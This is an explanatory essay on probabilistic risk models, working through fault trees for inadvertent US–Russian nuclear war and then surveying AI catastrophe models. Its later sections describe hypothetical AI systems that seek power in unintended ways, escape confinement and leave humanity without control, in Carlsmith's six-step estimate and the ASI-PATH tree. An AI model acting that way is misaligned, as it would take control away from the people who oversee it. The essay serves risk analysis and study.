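# Probabilistic models of nuclear war and pandemics as templates for modelling AI catastrophe

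## Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for estimating the chance of a disaster. The analyst lists the ways the disaster could happen, gives each step a probability or a rate, and combines them. Engineers developed PRA for missiles, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where serious accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Other analysts later applied it to nuclear war started by mistake, bioterrorism and pandemics. More recently, some have applied it to catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), including those in which people misuse AI systems and those in which they lose control of them.

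Some of the same researchers have applied similar methods to both nuclear war and AI. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. Four years later, Barrett and Baum drew similar diagrams for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They then returned to nuclear war with de Neufville in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018).

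The United States and Russia have never fought a nuclear war, and no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often either occurs. There is only partial information, such as how often warning systems give false alarms or how often a safeguard fails. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks combine such information into an estimate of the overall probability.

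### Starting from the disaster

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with one unwanted outcome and traces back the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers call the outcome at the head of the tree the top event; "missiles launched at a false alarm" would be one. Gates connect it to the events below. An AND gate passes a fault upward only if everything beneath it happens: the alarm sounds AND the officers on duty fail to see that it is false. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs: a faulty computer chip OR a training tape loaded at the wrong time sets off the alarm. (Both have happened, as Barrett and colleagues note.)

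Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in 1962, in a safety study of the launch controls for Minuteman, an American intercontinental nuclear missile. The next year, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* divided the work among the missile's contractors, who were to calculate the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much, and recommend corrections. Boeing told them to assume that failures occur at random and to start from a system "properly connected and properly operated". These assumptions suit relays and switches better than a president deciding in a few minutes whether to believe a warning.

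Suppose a warning system has two checks, a false alarm reaches the country's leaders only if both checks miss it, and both run off one power supply and miss everything when it fails. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, here a false alarm reaching the leaders, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This system has two minimal cut sets, "false alarm, first check fails, second check fails" and "false alarm, power lost".

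An analyst can learn a good deal from these lists before adding any numbers. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, point out that a cut set with only one event marks a weak link, since that event alone causes the disaster. Several identical parts in a cut set, such as three identical valves, can give less protection than they appear to, because one manufacturing defect could jam them all.

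To estimate the probability of a fault tree's top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. This sum is slightly too high because two cut sets can occur together. For example, if two independent causes each have a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring is 9.75%, while adding gives 10%. The difference rarely matters when the probabilities are small.

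In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) advise extending a fault tree down to component failures for which data exist. This is sound advice for a valve, but there may be no level of detail at which data exist for a leader's decision to launch. They also warn that if the model is grossly wrong, a decision based on it will be too. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree includes only the causes that the analyst judged realistic.

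### Starting from the first event

An event tree runs the other way, starting with an event and branching forward, usually into success or failure at each step, until every path ends in an outcome. In the earlier example, without the power supply, suppose two false alarms arrive each year and each check misses 10% of the alarms that reach it. The first check stops 1.8 alarms a year, and the second stops 0.18 of the remaining 0.2. That leaves 0.02 a year that pass both, or one every fifty years.

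Each figure on an event tree is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given everything that happened earlier on that path. The second 10% above therefore applies only to alarms that the first check has missed, so testing the second check on ordinary alarms would not establish it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches an event tree for AI. It starts with a developer releasing a model that can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. The first branch is whether criminals adapt the model. If they do, the next is whether existing defences catch the new method, and if those fail, the last is whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

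In practice, analysts use the two diagrams together. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree supplies the probability at a branch where the failure has many causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both. The analysis can become unwieldy. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a risk assessment for the Space Shuttle can include tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

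### From a rate to a probability

The 0.02 alarms a year that pass both checks are a hazard rate: the expected number of events per unit of time. A rate isn't a probability, and it can be larger than one (two false alarms a year, for instance). The chance of at least one event during a time t, when events arrive at a constant rate x and independently of one another, is

P = 1 − exp(−xt)

The formula follows from the chance that no event happens. If the period is divided into n short slices, each with a chance xt/n of an event, the chance of no event in any slice is (1 − xt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−xt) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − exp(−xt).

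At a rate of 0.02 events per year, the probability P of at least one event in a single year is 1.98%, so close to the rate that people often use the two interchangeably. Over fifty years, the expected number of events is exactly one, but P is 63%, because some fifty-year periods would contain more than one event and others none.

Barrett and colleagues build their nuclear model on this formula. They add the rates where an OR gate joins several sources of false alarm, and they multiply the rate by the probability of any condition that an AND gate adds, such as a leader choosing to launch. Multiplying two yearly rates would give a meaningless result in units of per year squared. They also invert the formula to convert a survey's ten-year probabilities into annual rates. A 5% chance over ten years is about 0.005 a year.

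All of this assumes a constant rate and independent events. That may be approximately true over one year, but it is a strong assumption over fifty years of changing weapons and governments.

### Carrying uncertain inputs through

An estimate such as "a check fails 10% of the time" is uncertain, and analysts usually represent that uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each single figure with a range and a judgment of how likely the values in it are. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the answer, and repeats the process thousands of times to produce a spread of answers. Barrett and colleagues used 10,000 draws.

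Suppose both checks have the same failure chance, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The rate of alarms getting through then ranges from 0.005 to 0.045 a year, with 90% of draws between 0.006 and 0.042. The average is about 0.022, slightly above the earlier 0.02, because the rate depends on the square of the failure chance, and a failure chance above 10% raises the rate more than one equally far below 10% lowers it. In models with wider ranges, a few extreme draws can pull the mean well above the median (the middle value), so it matters which of the two a report puts in its summary.

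Drawing a separate value for each check would narrow the spread, because a high draw for one would often be offset by a low draw for the other. So the analyst must also decide which inputs move together, and the number of pairs to consider grows quickly. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs in a model with five inputs and forty-five in a model with ten. They write that most current AI risk models treat the inputs as independent, which they think is rarely justified.

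Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale that the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell set out in 1996, which ranks six levels of risk analysis from least to most ambitious. At the first level, the analyst only names the hazard. The next three levels give a worst case, a plausible upper bound and a single best estimate. The fifth covers the full spread of outcomes with a curve giving the chance of losses at least as large as any given size. The sixth gives a family of such curves, and the distance between them shows how far the experts or the data disagree.

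### When the checks fail together

Now the warning system is the same, except that each check's miss rate depends on whether there is an international crisis. During a crisis, which is 10% of the time, operators are tense and an attack seems believable, so each check misses 55% of false alarms. The other 90% of the time, each check misses only 5%. False alarms arrive at the same rate in both states, and within each state the two checks fail independently.

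| State | Share of time | Chance that each check fails | Chance that both fail | Alarms passing per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 10% | 55% | 30.25% | 0.0605 |
| Calm | 90% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0045 |
| Whole year | 100% | 10% | 3.25% | 0.065 |

Each check still fails 10% of the time overall, so an engineer who tested the checks one at a time across the year would measure the same failure rates as before. But 0.065 alarms a year now get through all the checks, more than three times the earlier figure, and 93% of these get through during a crisis. The chance that at least one alarm gets through in thirty years rises from 45% to 86%.

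A Bayesian network, a diagram designed for this situation, has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first affects the second. Here, arrows would run from "crisis" to each of the two checks. Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The table for a check would show a 55% chance of failure in a crisis and a 5% chance in calm conditions.

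Analysts can also use the network to update the probabilities when evidence comes in. If the first check misses a false alarm, the chance that a crisis is under way rises from 10% to 55%, and the chance that the second check will miss the same alarm rises from 10% to 32.5%.

The second branch of the event tree should have used that 32.5%, and with it the tree also gives the right answer. A fault tree works too if the analyst splits it into a crisis branch and a calm branch, as Barrett and colleagues do with periods of high and low tension between the two countries. The simple version went wrong by using the overall 10% twice, which a careful analyst can avoid with any of the diagrams. The split is easy with one shared cause, but ten causes, each present or absent, give 1,024 combinations to keep apart. With a network, the analyst can leave out combinations of variables that have no bearing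 on each other.

Bayesian networks also have drawbacks. A node with ten yes-or-no variables pointing to it needs a table of 1,024 rows, and when data are scarce, experts have to fill in much of it by judgment. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a crisis that raises alert levels, which then deepen the crisis. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows themselves are a strong assumption that is hard to test.

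An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and one for what the decision-maker values. In the example, it could show whether a third check would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. Jackson and colleagues list it with the other diagrams as a candidate for modelling AI risk, and report no consensus on which diagram suits which danger.

### The models and three views of them

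Models of AI catastrophe use all of these tools. Barrett and Baum's 2017 fault trees contain no numbers. Murray and colleagues (2025) follow a misuse scenario step by step and run a Monte Carlo simulation on experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues have proposed a Bayesian network. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) prefer broad bands of likelihood to exact probabilities. The British government also uses bands in its National Risk Register, which covers dangers from pandemics to cyber attacks.

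| Subject | Builder | Year | Form | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | Barrett and colleagues | 2013 | Fault tree with Monte Carlo simulation | Annual probability: mean 0.02, median 0.009, 90% interval 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Catastrophe from artificial superintelligence | Barrett and Baum | 2017 | Fault tree | Pathways, no probabilities |
| Misuse of AI, mainly cyber attacks | Murray and colleagues | 2025 | Step-by-step scenarios with Monte Carlo simulation | Range for expected yearly damage |
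| Harm to society from AI systems | Wisakanto and colleagues | 2025 | Risk pathways | Risk levels in bands |
| AI-enabled cyber threats | Jackson and colleagues | By 2026 | Bayesian network | Probability of crossing a risk threshold |
| National emergencies, including pandemics | British government | 2025 edition | Risk matrix | Position on a grid of likelihood and impact |

The cryptographer Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysts should compute probabilities even for events that have never occurred. He says they can estimate the risk of a major nuclear war by studying the sequences of events that could lead to one. Others hold that analysts should decline to give a number for an unprecedented event because there is nothing to check it against. Still others would have planners plan for a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a danger that they judge plausible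 enough to prepare for.

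## A fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war

The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues is the most fully worked-out example of computing such a probability. It covers only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. It excludes deliberate first strikes, as well as accidental or unauthorised launches, in which safeguards fail and a missile is launched without an order from the country's leaders.

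Barrett and colleagues wanted a yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war so that they could compare measures for reducing the risk. This would also let people compare nuclear war with asteroids and pandemics, whose risks analysts often express in the same way. They looked for a plausible range for each input rather than a single best value, and they advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any specific output.

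### From an alarm to a launch

Both countries use satellites to detect the hot gases of a missile launch and radars to detect missiles in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) runs the American system. When one sensor system detects a possible attack, NORAD holds a Missile Display Conference and its operators investigate. If they find a false alarm, the process ends. If a second sensor system also detects the attack, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. If it then has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference and briefs the president and the secretary of defense. They have to decide, before the incoming warheads can prevent a coordinated response, whether to launch.

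The model treats Russia's procedure as having roughly the same steps. *Appendix and Supplement*, the article's online companion (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), sets out the public record on each step. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year. It held no Threat Assessment Conferences in four of those years and two in each of the other three. The United States is not known to have held a Missile Attack Conference. The nearest equivalent occurred in Russia in 1995, when Norway launched a scientific rocket that at first resembled a submarine-launched Trident missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to retaliate.

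### Calm and crisis

The top event of the tree is a launch by either country in response to a false alarm. Below it, an OR gate joins a branch for calm periods and a branch for crises. The calm branch requires that a false alarm reach a Threat Assessment Conference, that officers promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and that the leaders choose to launch.

The crisis branch has the same steps, but alarms enter it more easily. The appendix quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards an attack, so one sensor can supply the second sign. Even a sensor that stopped working could count as a positive sign, because NORAD worried about sabotage. During a crisis, the model therefore treats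 an ordinary display-level alarm as a serious one if the operators can't resolve it before the leaders run out of time.

Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. If operators take y minutes on average and the leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the end is exp(−w/y). The most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. The time available depends on which country receives the alarm and on where the missile seems to come from:

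| Country receiving the alarm | Apparent attack | Most likely decision time in a crisis | Chance that the alarm is still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based missile | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% |
| United States | Submarine missile | 3.25 minutes | 40% |
| Russia | Land-based missile | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Russia | Submarine missile | About zero | Nearly 100% |

The chance of a crisis starting in any year follows a triangular distribution, which is defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The minimum is 0, in case such crises no longer happen. The most likely value is 0.02, or one in fifty years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The maximum is 0.06, or three in fifty years. In the model, a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. The Cuban crisis is usually said to have lasted 13 days, but American forces stayed on raised alert for 30.

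On these figures, the two countries spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, or 0.16% of the time. But in a single three-week crisis, their warning systems would produce a total of about 17 display-level alarms, with only a one-in-ten chance of any alarm that a second sensor confirms. Display-level alarms are harmless in calm times, but in a crisis, any that look like a submarine attack on Russia would almost certainly last longer than the time available for a decision. This is how crises can account for about half of the average risk in the model despite taking up so little of the year.

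### Working the calm branch by hand

Nobody has ever launched at a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues count effectively no cases of a serious alarm that officers promoted to a Missile Attack Conference. To estimate the probability p of something that has never happened, they begin by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Updating on that record gives the distribution

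f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)^n

which has a mean of 1/(n + 2). After eight trials without an event, for example, the mean estimate is 10%.

In the American data, serious false alarms (those that reached a Threat Assessment Conference) averaged 6/7 a year. If Russia had as many, the two countries together had 1.71 a year. Barrett and colleagues assume that warning systems and procedures stayed much the same from 1975 to 2012. Over those 37 years, the two countries would have had about 63 serious false alarms. (Barrett and colleagues don't print the number their model uses, so the 63 is a reconstruction from their rates.) If officers promoted none of the 63, the mean chance of promotion is 1/65.

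For the leaders' decision in calm times, n is 1. The single trial is the Norwegian rocket, when Russia's leaders could have launched and didn't, so the mean chance of a launch is 1/3. Multiplying the three figures gives

1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 launches a year

The published mean is 0.02 for the whole tree and 0.01 for the crisis branch alone, which implies about 0.01 for the calm branch. The hand calculation is therefore close to the result of the full simulation.

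This answer depends mainly on the 37 years that passed without a promotion, and hardly at all on the number of alarms. With x serious alarms a year, the formula gives x/(37x + 2) Missile Attack Conferences a year, which can never exceed 1/37, or about 0.027. More alarms create more opportunities for a mistake, but they also lengthen the record of alarms that went no further, and the two effects nearly cancel.

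When Barrett and colleagues ran the model with lower alarm rates, the risk fell by less than the alarm rate did, because having fewer alarms raised the estimated chance that each would be promoted. In the hand calculation, halving the number of alarms lowers the risk from the calm branch by only 3%.

Better sensors could still help. If a new radar halved the number of alarms from tomorrow, the estimate for the calm branch would fall by about half, because the 63 past alarms would still count as evidence that officers stop false alarms. Barrett and colleagues instead lowered the alarm rate for the whole period since 1975, which also removed half of that evidence.

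### The decision to launch

The tree multiplies every alarm by the chance that leaders would launch, which is the step with the least evidence. With one past case, the 90% range for a launch decision in calm times runs from 2.5% to 78%. For a crisis there is no past case, so the model gives every value from 0 to 1 equal probability, and the average is one half. Barrett and colleagues write that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here. The model leaves out most of the large literature on how leaders make nuclear decisions.

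Even the one case is doubtful. Barrett's 2016 paper for the American research organisation RAND, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, notes that the available history does not clearly show that Russia's top leaders ever thought the rocket was a submarine missile. If they didn't, they never faced the decision and n should be 0. The mean chance of a launch then rises to 1/2, and the calm branch rises from 0.009 to 0.013. Excluding the most alarming incident in the record therefore raises the estimated risk, because that incident is also the only evidence that leaders show restraint.

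If the case is kept, the model uses the wrong rule to estimate the chance of promotion, because that rule is for events that have never happened. The appendix rates the rocket as roughly equivalent to a Missile Attack Conference, which suggests that one false alarm did get that far. Counting one promotion in 63 alarms would raise the mean from 1/65 to 2/65 and double the calm branch to about 0.018.

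The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. One convention treats all probabilities as equally likely. Another common one, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1, and gives a mean of 1/(2n + 2) after n trials without an event. With the same record as before, it puts the calm branch at 0.003 a year, about a third of the original figure. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are better suited to giving a range than a best estimate, and that the best estimate depends on the method.

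With these changes, the mean for the calm branch ranges from 0.003 to 0.018. That range isn't huge compared with the uncertainty Barrett and colleagues report, but the changes come from how an analyst classifies one 1995 incident and what the analyst assumes before looking at any evidence, not from new facts about missiles or radars.

### Nuclear terrorism as a false signal

The tree's second source of false alarms is nuclear terrorism. Terrorists might set off a nuclear weapon in the United States or Russia, or launch one country's missile at the other, and the victim might blame the other country. Barrett and colleagues start from a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The most common answer was 5%, or about 0.005 a year, though Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's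 design pushed the answers up. Of the respondents, 79% thought that terrorists, not a government, would be responsible.

The attack must also meet three conditions: it happens in the United States or Russia, it looks like a missile attack by the other country, and officers promote the alarm. The model lets the probability of each condition fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which Barrett and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. If each probability is set to its average of one half, the rate is 0.005 × 0.79 × 1/8, or about 0.0005 a year. The published median is 0.0006 a year, compared with 0.01 for ordinary false alarms.

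If leaders believe alarms only during a crisis, the figure for terrorism drops to 0.0000008, because terrorists in the model strike at random moments and only 0.16% of moments fall in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues point out that terrorists might wait for a crisis or try to cause one, in which case the figure could be far too low. Their finding that terrorism adds little to the risk depends on the assumption of random timing.

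### What the model gives

Barrett and colleagues report results under two assumptions. In the base case, Danger Calm, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the alternative, Safe Calm, leaders would never launch in response to an alarm in calm times, so only the crisis branch of the fault tree contributes to the estimated risk.

| Annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
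|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Median if one country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The upper end of the base-case interval is 350 times the lower end, and the most likely values are near the lower end. The mean corresponds to one war in fifty years, and the median to less than one in a hundred years.

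The published tables aren't fully consistent. In the base case, the median for ordinary false alarms that reach a Missile Attack Conference is about 0.01 a year. If leaders launch in response to a third or a half of these on average, the median for launches should be well below the published 0.009. Rounding to one significant digit explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Barrett and colleagues also found that four uncertain inputs contributed most to the spread in the results: the decision times for display-level alarms, the yearly number of serious alarms, the chance that an apparent attack comes from land rather than a submarine, and the chance that leaders launch. The likelihood of nuclear terrorism is also very uncertain in the model, but this makes little difference because ordinary false alarms are so much more common.

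Moving submarines farther away has a large effect because it gives leaders more time to decide. David Mosher and colleagues proposed that each country keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In a crisis, Russian leaders would then have about 16 minutes, instead of almost none, to respond to an alarm that looked like a submarine attack, and the share of such alarms still unresolved when time ran out would fall from nearly 100% to about 1%. If both countries did this, the median would fall by two thirds in the base case and by nine tenths in Safe Calm.

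The other measure, suggested by Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, is for each country to secretly take its forces off alert part of the time. An attacker could never be sure of catching them unprepared, so deterrence would survive. In the model, an alarm during lowered alert never leads to a launch. The risk therefore falls by about half if both countries lower their alert half the time, and by about a quarter if only one does. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, so the simulation adds little.

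Both measures could create dangers that the tree leaves out. A country might exploit the other's trust in a submarine agreement to launch a surprise attack from close range. The first country able to detect the other's alert level might be tempted to strike when that level was low. In its summary of the study, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three researchers worked, called for assessing the effects on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before recommending either measure. A model of inadvertent war can show that a measure lowers the risk of inadvertent war, but not that it makes nuclear war less likely overall.

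### Checking the estimate against the record

There has been no inadvertent nuclear war, and that sets a limit on how high the probability can plausibly be. If the yearly probability is p and the years are independent, the chance of 37 years without a war is (1 − p)^37. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/37) ≈ 0.08

If the true annual probability of inadvertent nuclear war were above 0.08, the chance of going this long without one would be less than 5%. Barrett and colleagues say that one could therefore reject, with 95% confidence, a model whose mean estimate was above 0.08. Their model's mean estimate is 0.02, so this test does not reject it.

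The test is weak, though. At a yearly probability of 0.02, the chance of 37 years without a war is 47%. It is more than 99% at 0.0002, the bottom of the base-case interval, and 7% at 0.07, the top. The record therefore can't rule out any value in the interval, and it would take 148 years without a war to reject 0.02. Barrett and colleagues expect many readers to feel that 8% is too high for the test to be of much use. They think it could be more productive to check individual assumptions as new data on false alarms become available.

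The test isn't independent of the model either, so the model could hardly have failed it. The calm branch already uses the absence of promoted alarms over the same 37 years as evidence, which keeps its mean below 0.01 whatever the alarm rate.

Barrett and colleagues also compare their median with Hellman's estimate of one percent a year for nuclear war from all causes. The agreement offers limited support, because they took their crisis figures from Hellman, who aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

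### Limits that the researchers state

Barrett and colleagues say that the uniform distributions they used where they had almost no evidence probably push the result up. They think their crisis rate may also be too high, since it rests mainly on the Cold War, although they add that relations could get worse again. But the tree leaves out many possible ways for the system to fail, so they warn that the overall risk may be higher than their estimate. They don't estimate which bias is larger.

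The alarm data covered only seven years, a small sample even if nothing has changed since, and were about thirty years old when the article came out. NORAD has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the lack of known later alarms doesn't show that they stopped. Other kinds of mistake continued. In 2007 six American nuclear-armed cruise missiles were carried on a flight by mistake, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

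There were no comparable figures for Russia, so Barrett and colleagues used the American ones. They sampled the inputs independently except where the tree makes one depend on another. They set the probability of a crisis outside the model, so the tree does not account for the fact that a president who escalates a dispute makes a crisis more likely.

### The 2016 fault trees

In the RAND paper, Barrett redrew the false-alarm tree and added two more, without giving probabilities for any of them. He argued that the United States seemed to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, and suggested that fault trees could be part of one.

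The new false-alarm tree has nearly the same structure as the old one but leaves out nuclear terrorism, which had looked minor in the 2013 results. Barrett still thought leaders and warning crews should allow for it. He also drew attention to crises that only one side notices. In 1983, Soviet leaders mistakenly believed for a time that the NATO exercise Able Archer was cover for a nuclear strike. The 2013 model's most likely crisis rate excludes such cases because it counts only the Cuban crisis.

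The state of Russia's satellites also undermined the assumption that the old alarm rates still applied. Russia had no working early-warning satellites from 2014 until November 2015, and then it had one. Barrett imagines that the only satellite with a view of the northern United States detects flares near the missile fields, and orbital debris then destroys the satellite. The operators can't tell whether the flares came from missiles, a gas fire or sunlight on clouds, and they have to consider whether someone sabotaged the satellite. In the 2013 model's calm branch, a second type of sensor must confirm the first, which is a safeguard only if both types work.

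The second tree covers a conventional war near Russia's borders that turns nuclear. Its top event is Russia launching its long-range missiles after using smaller nuclear weapons in response to an American action. The tree separates two ways that an American action could cross the line at which Russia would use the smaller weapons. Commanders might order a strike without realising that Russia would see it as crossing the line, such as an air raid on command posts that Russia needs to control its nuclear forces. Or they might know where the line is, but a pilot might bomb the wrong target.

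In the third tree, the danger comes from Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a semi-automatic Russian system that the Soviet Union reportedly developed in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Its sensors monitor for the light, radioactivity, shock waves and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detect one and communication with the leadership is lost, an officer in a bunker can launch without further orders. The system is supposedly off in calm times.

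A false alarm here requires an unlikely combination of events. Something that resembles a nuclear explosion, such as an exploding meteoroid or a terrorist bomb, must occur near Moscow at about the same time as communications fail. Russia must also have switched the system on, and the officer must let the launch go ahead. Meteoroids explode with the energy of at least a thousand tons of TNT about eight times a year worldwide, but very few would do so near Moscow during a crisis.

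One event in this tree is "existence of actual operational Perimeter system". Western analysts disagree about how far Russia ever deployed it. False alarms happen at some rate, but the system either works or it doesn't, so a probability for this event would only express how unsure the analyst is.

The trees are also not independent. Some analysts argue that a reliable Dead Hand could make Russia less likely to launch in response to a false alarm, because its leaders could wait and still be confident of retaliation. The system would then lower the risk in the first tree while creating the risk in the third, so an analyst would have to combine the trees to estimate its total effect.

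The 2018 model by Baum and colleagues covers 14 scenarios, most of them outside the 2013 tree. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) focuses on the design of the command systems. She argues that engineers helped prevent a catastrophe by using conservative techniques and keeping software out of critical functions. She recommends avoiding unnecessary complexity and relying on less technology.

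## Models of AI catastrophe built on the same methods

Barrett and Baum used a fault tree to model AI catastrophe in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). They had earlier built one for nuclear war with Hostetler, using seven years of alarm counts and one incident involving a Norwegian rocket. They had no comparable data for AI, so they based the new tree's structure on published arguments about what might happen.

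Researchers have since built quantitative models of AI risk, but most of these cover people using AI to commit crimes, a narrower problem than superintelligence.

### Trees and maps without estimates

The 2017 tree, which Barrett and Baum called ASI-PATH, covers one route to superintelligence. Researchers build a "seed" AI that improves its own design, and each improved version does the same until one is superintelligent. Broadly, for a catastrophe to follow, the AI must become too powerful for anyone to stop and must act in a way that causes one. The tree traces both conditions back to earlier failures, such as not confining the AI or not giving it safe goals. An influence diagram adds measures that could make particular failures less likely.

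Later that year, Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put illustrative numbers on part of the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used it to examine a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two prominent writers on the subject, over whether people could tell what values an AI holds, whether people could give an AI good values, and whether an AI might develop good values by itself. The estimated risk depended heavily on whose views they put into the model.

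The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project drew a much larger map. Its summary report (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022) covers the possible routes to highly capable AI, how fast progress might be, whether training could produce systems with goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how people might lose control. The project began from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements among AI safety researchers. The team built the map in software that accepts probabilities, so two people who disagree about the overall danger could enter their own and see which differences matter most. The report gives no estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

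### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans using a good understanding of the world. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

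| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, such as over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
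| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. His chain is an event tree with only one path drawn. Most of the probability leaves that path at two steps. The first step removes 35 percentage points, for the case where nobody can build the systems by 2070, and the third removes 31, for the case where safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones.

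In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. To reach 10% by changing only one step, he would have had to raise the third or the fifth from 40% to about 78%. Raising any one of the other four to 100% would not have been enough. Small changes to several steps can also double the final figure. Raising the first and fourth to 75%, the second to 92%, and the third and fifth to 46% gives slightly more than 10%.

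Splitting an argument into steps can also make the final probability too low. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give a step a probability near 100%, even when the earlier steps would make it almost certain, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. For example, multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives a probability of about 11%.

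### Estimating the damage from misuse

The step-by-step scenarios mentioned earlier come from SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, present their method as an adaptation of practices in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and cite the *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981. (Steve Barrett, the second author, is not the Anthony Barrett who worked on the nuclear models.)

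For misuse, the method uses four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 25, the success rate to 7% and the damage per success to $220,000. No factor has grown by more than 40%, but the expected damage has more than doubled, to $46 million a year. The ratio of the two totals, 2.3, is the uplift from AI.

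Murray and colleagues arrive at such figures in six steps. They first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyber attacks, this gave 560 possible combinations. They kept those that were plausible, that mostly resembled past attacks, and in which AI seemed likely to make a difference.

The second step is to break each scenario into parts, working backwards from a successful attack to the things it requires, as in a fault tree, and stopping when an expert could reasonably estimate each part. Smaller parts make it easier to see where AI helps most. Even small improvements compound. If an attack has five necessary steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 85% raises the attack's overall chance of success from 33% to 44%.

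But if a step is split into parts that are too small, the analyst may leave out ways for an attacker to succeed that an expert judging the whole step would have considered. Different experts may also imagine different methods for each part, so that their combined answers describe an attack that couldn't happen. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how. The 1981 handbook's advice to stop splitting at the level where data exist leads to the same choice.

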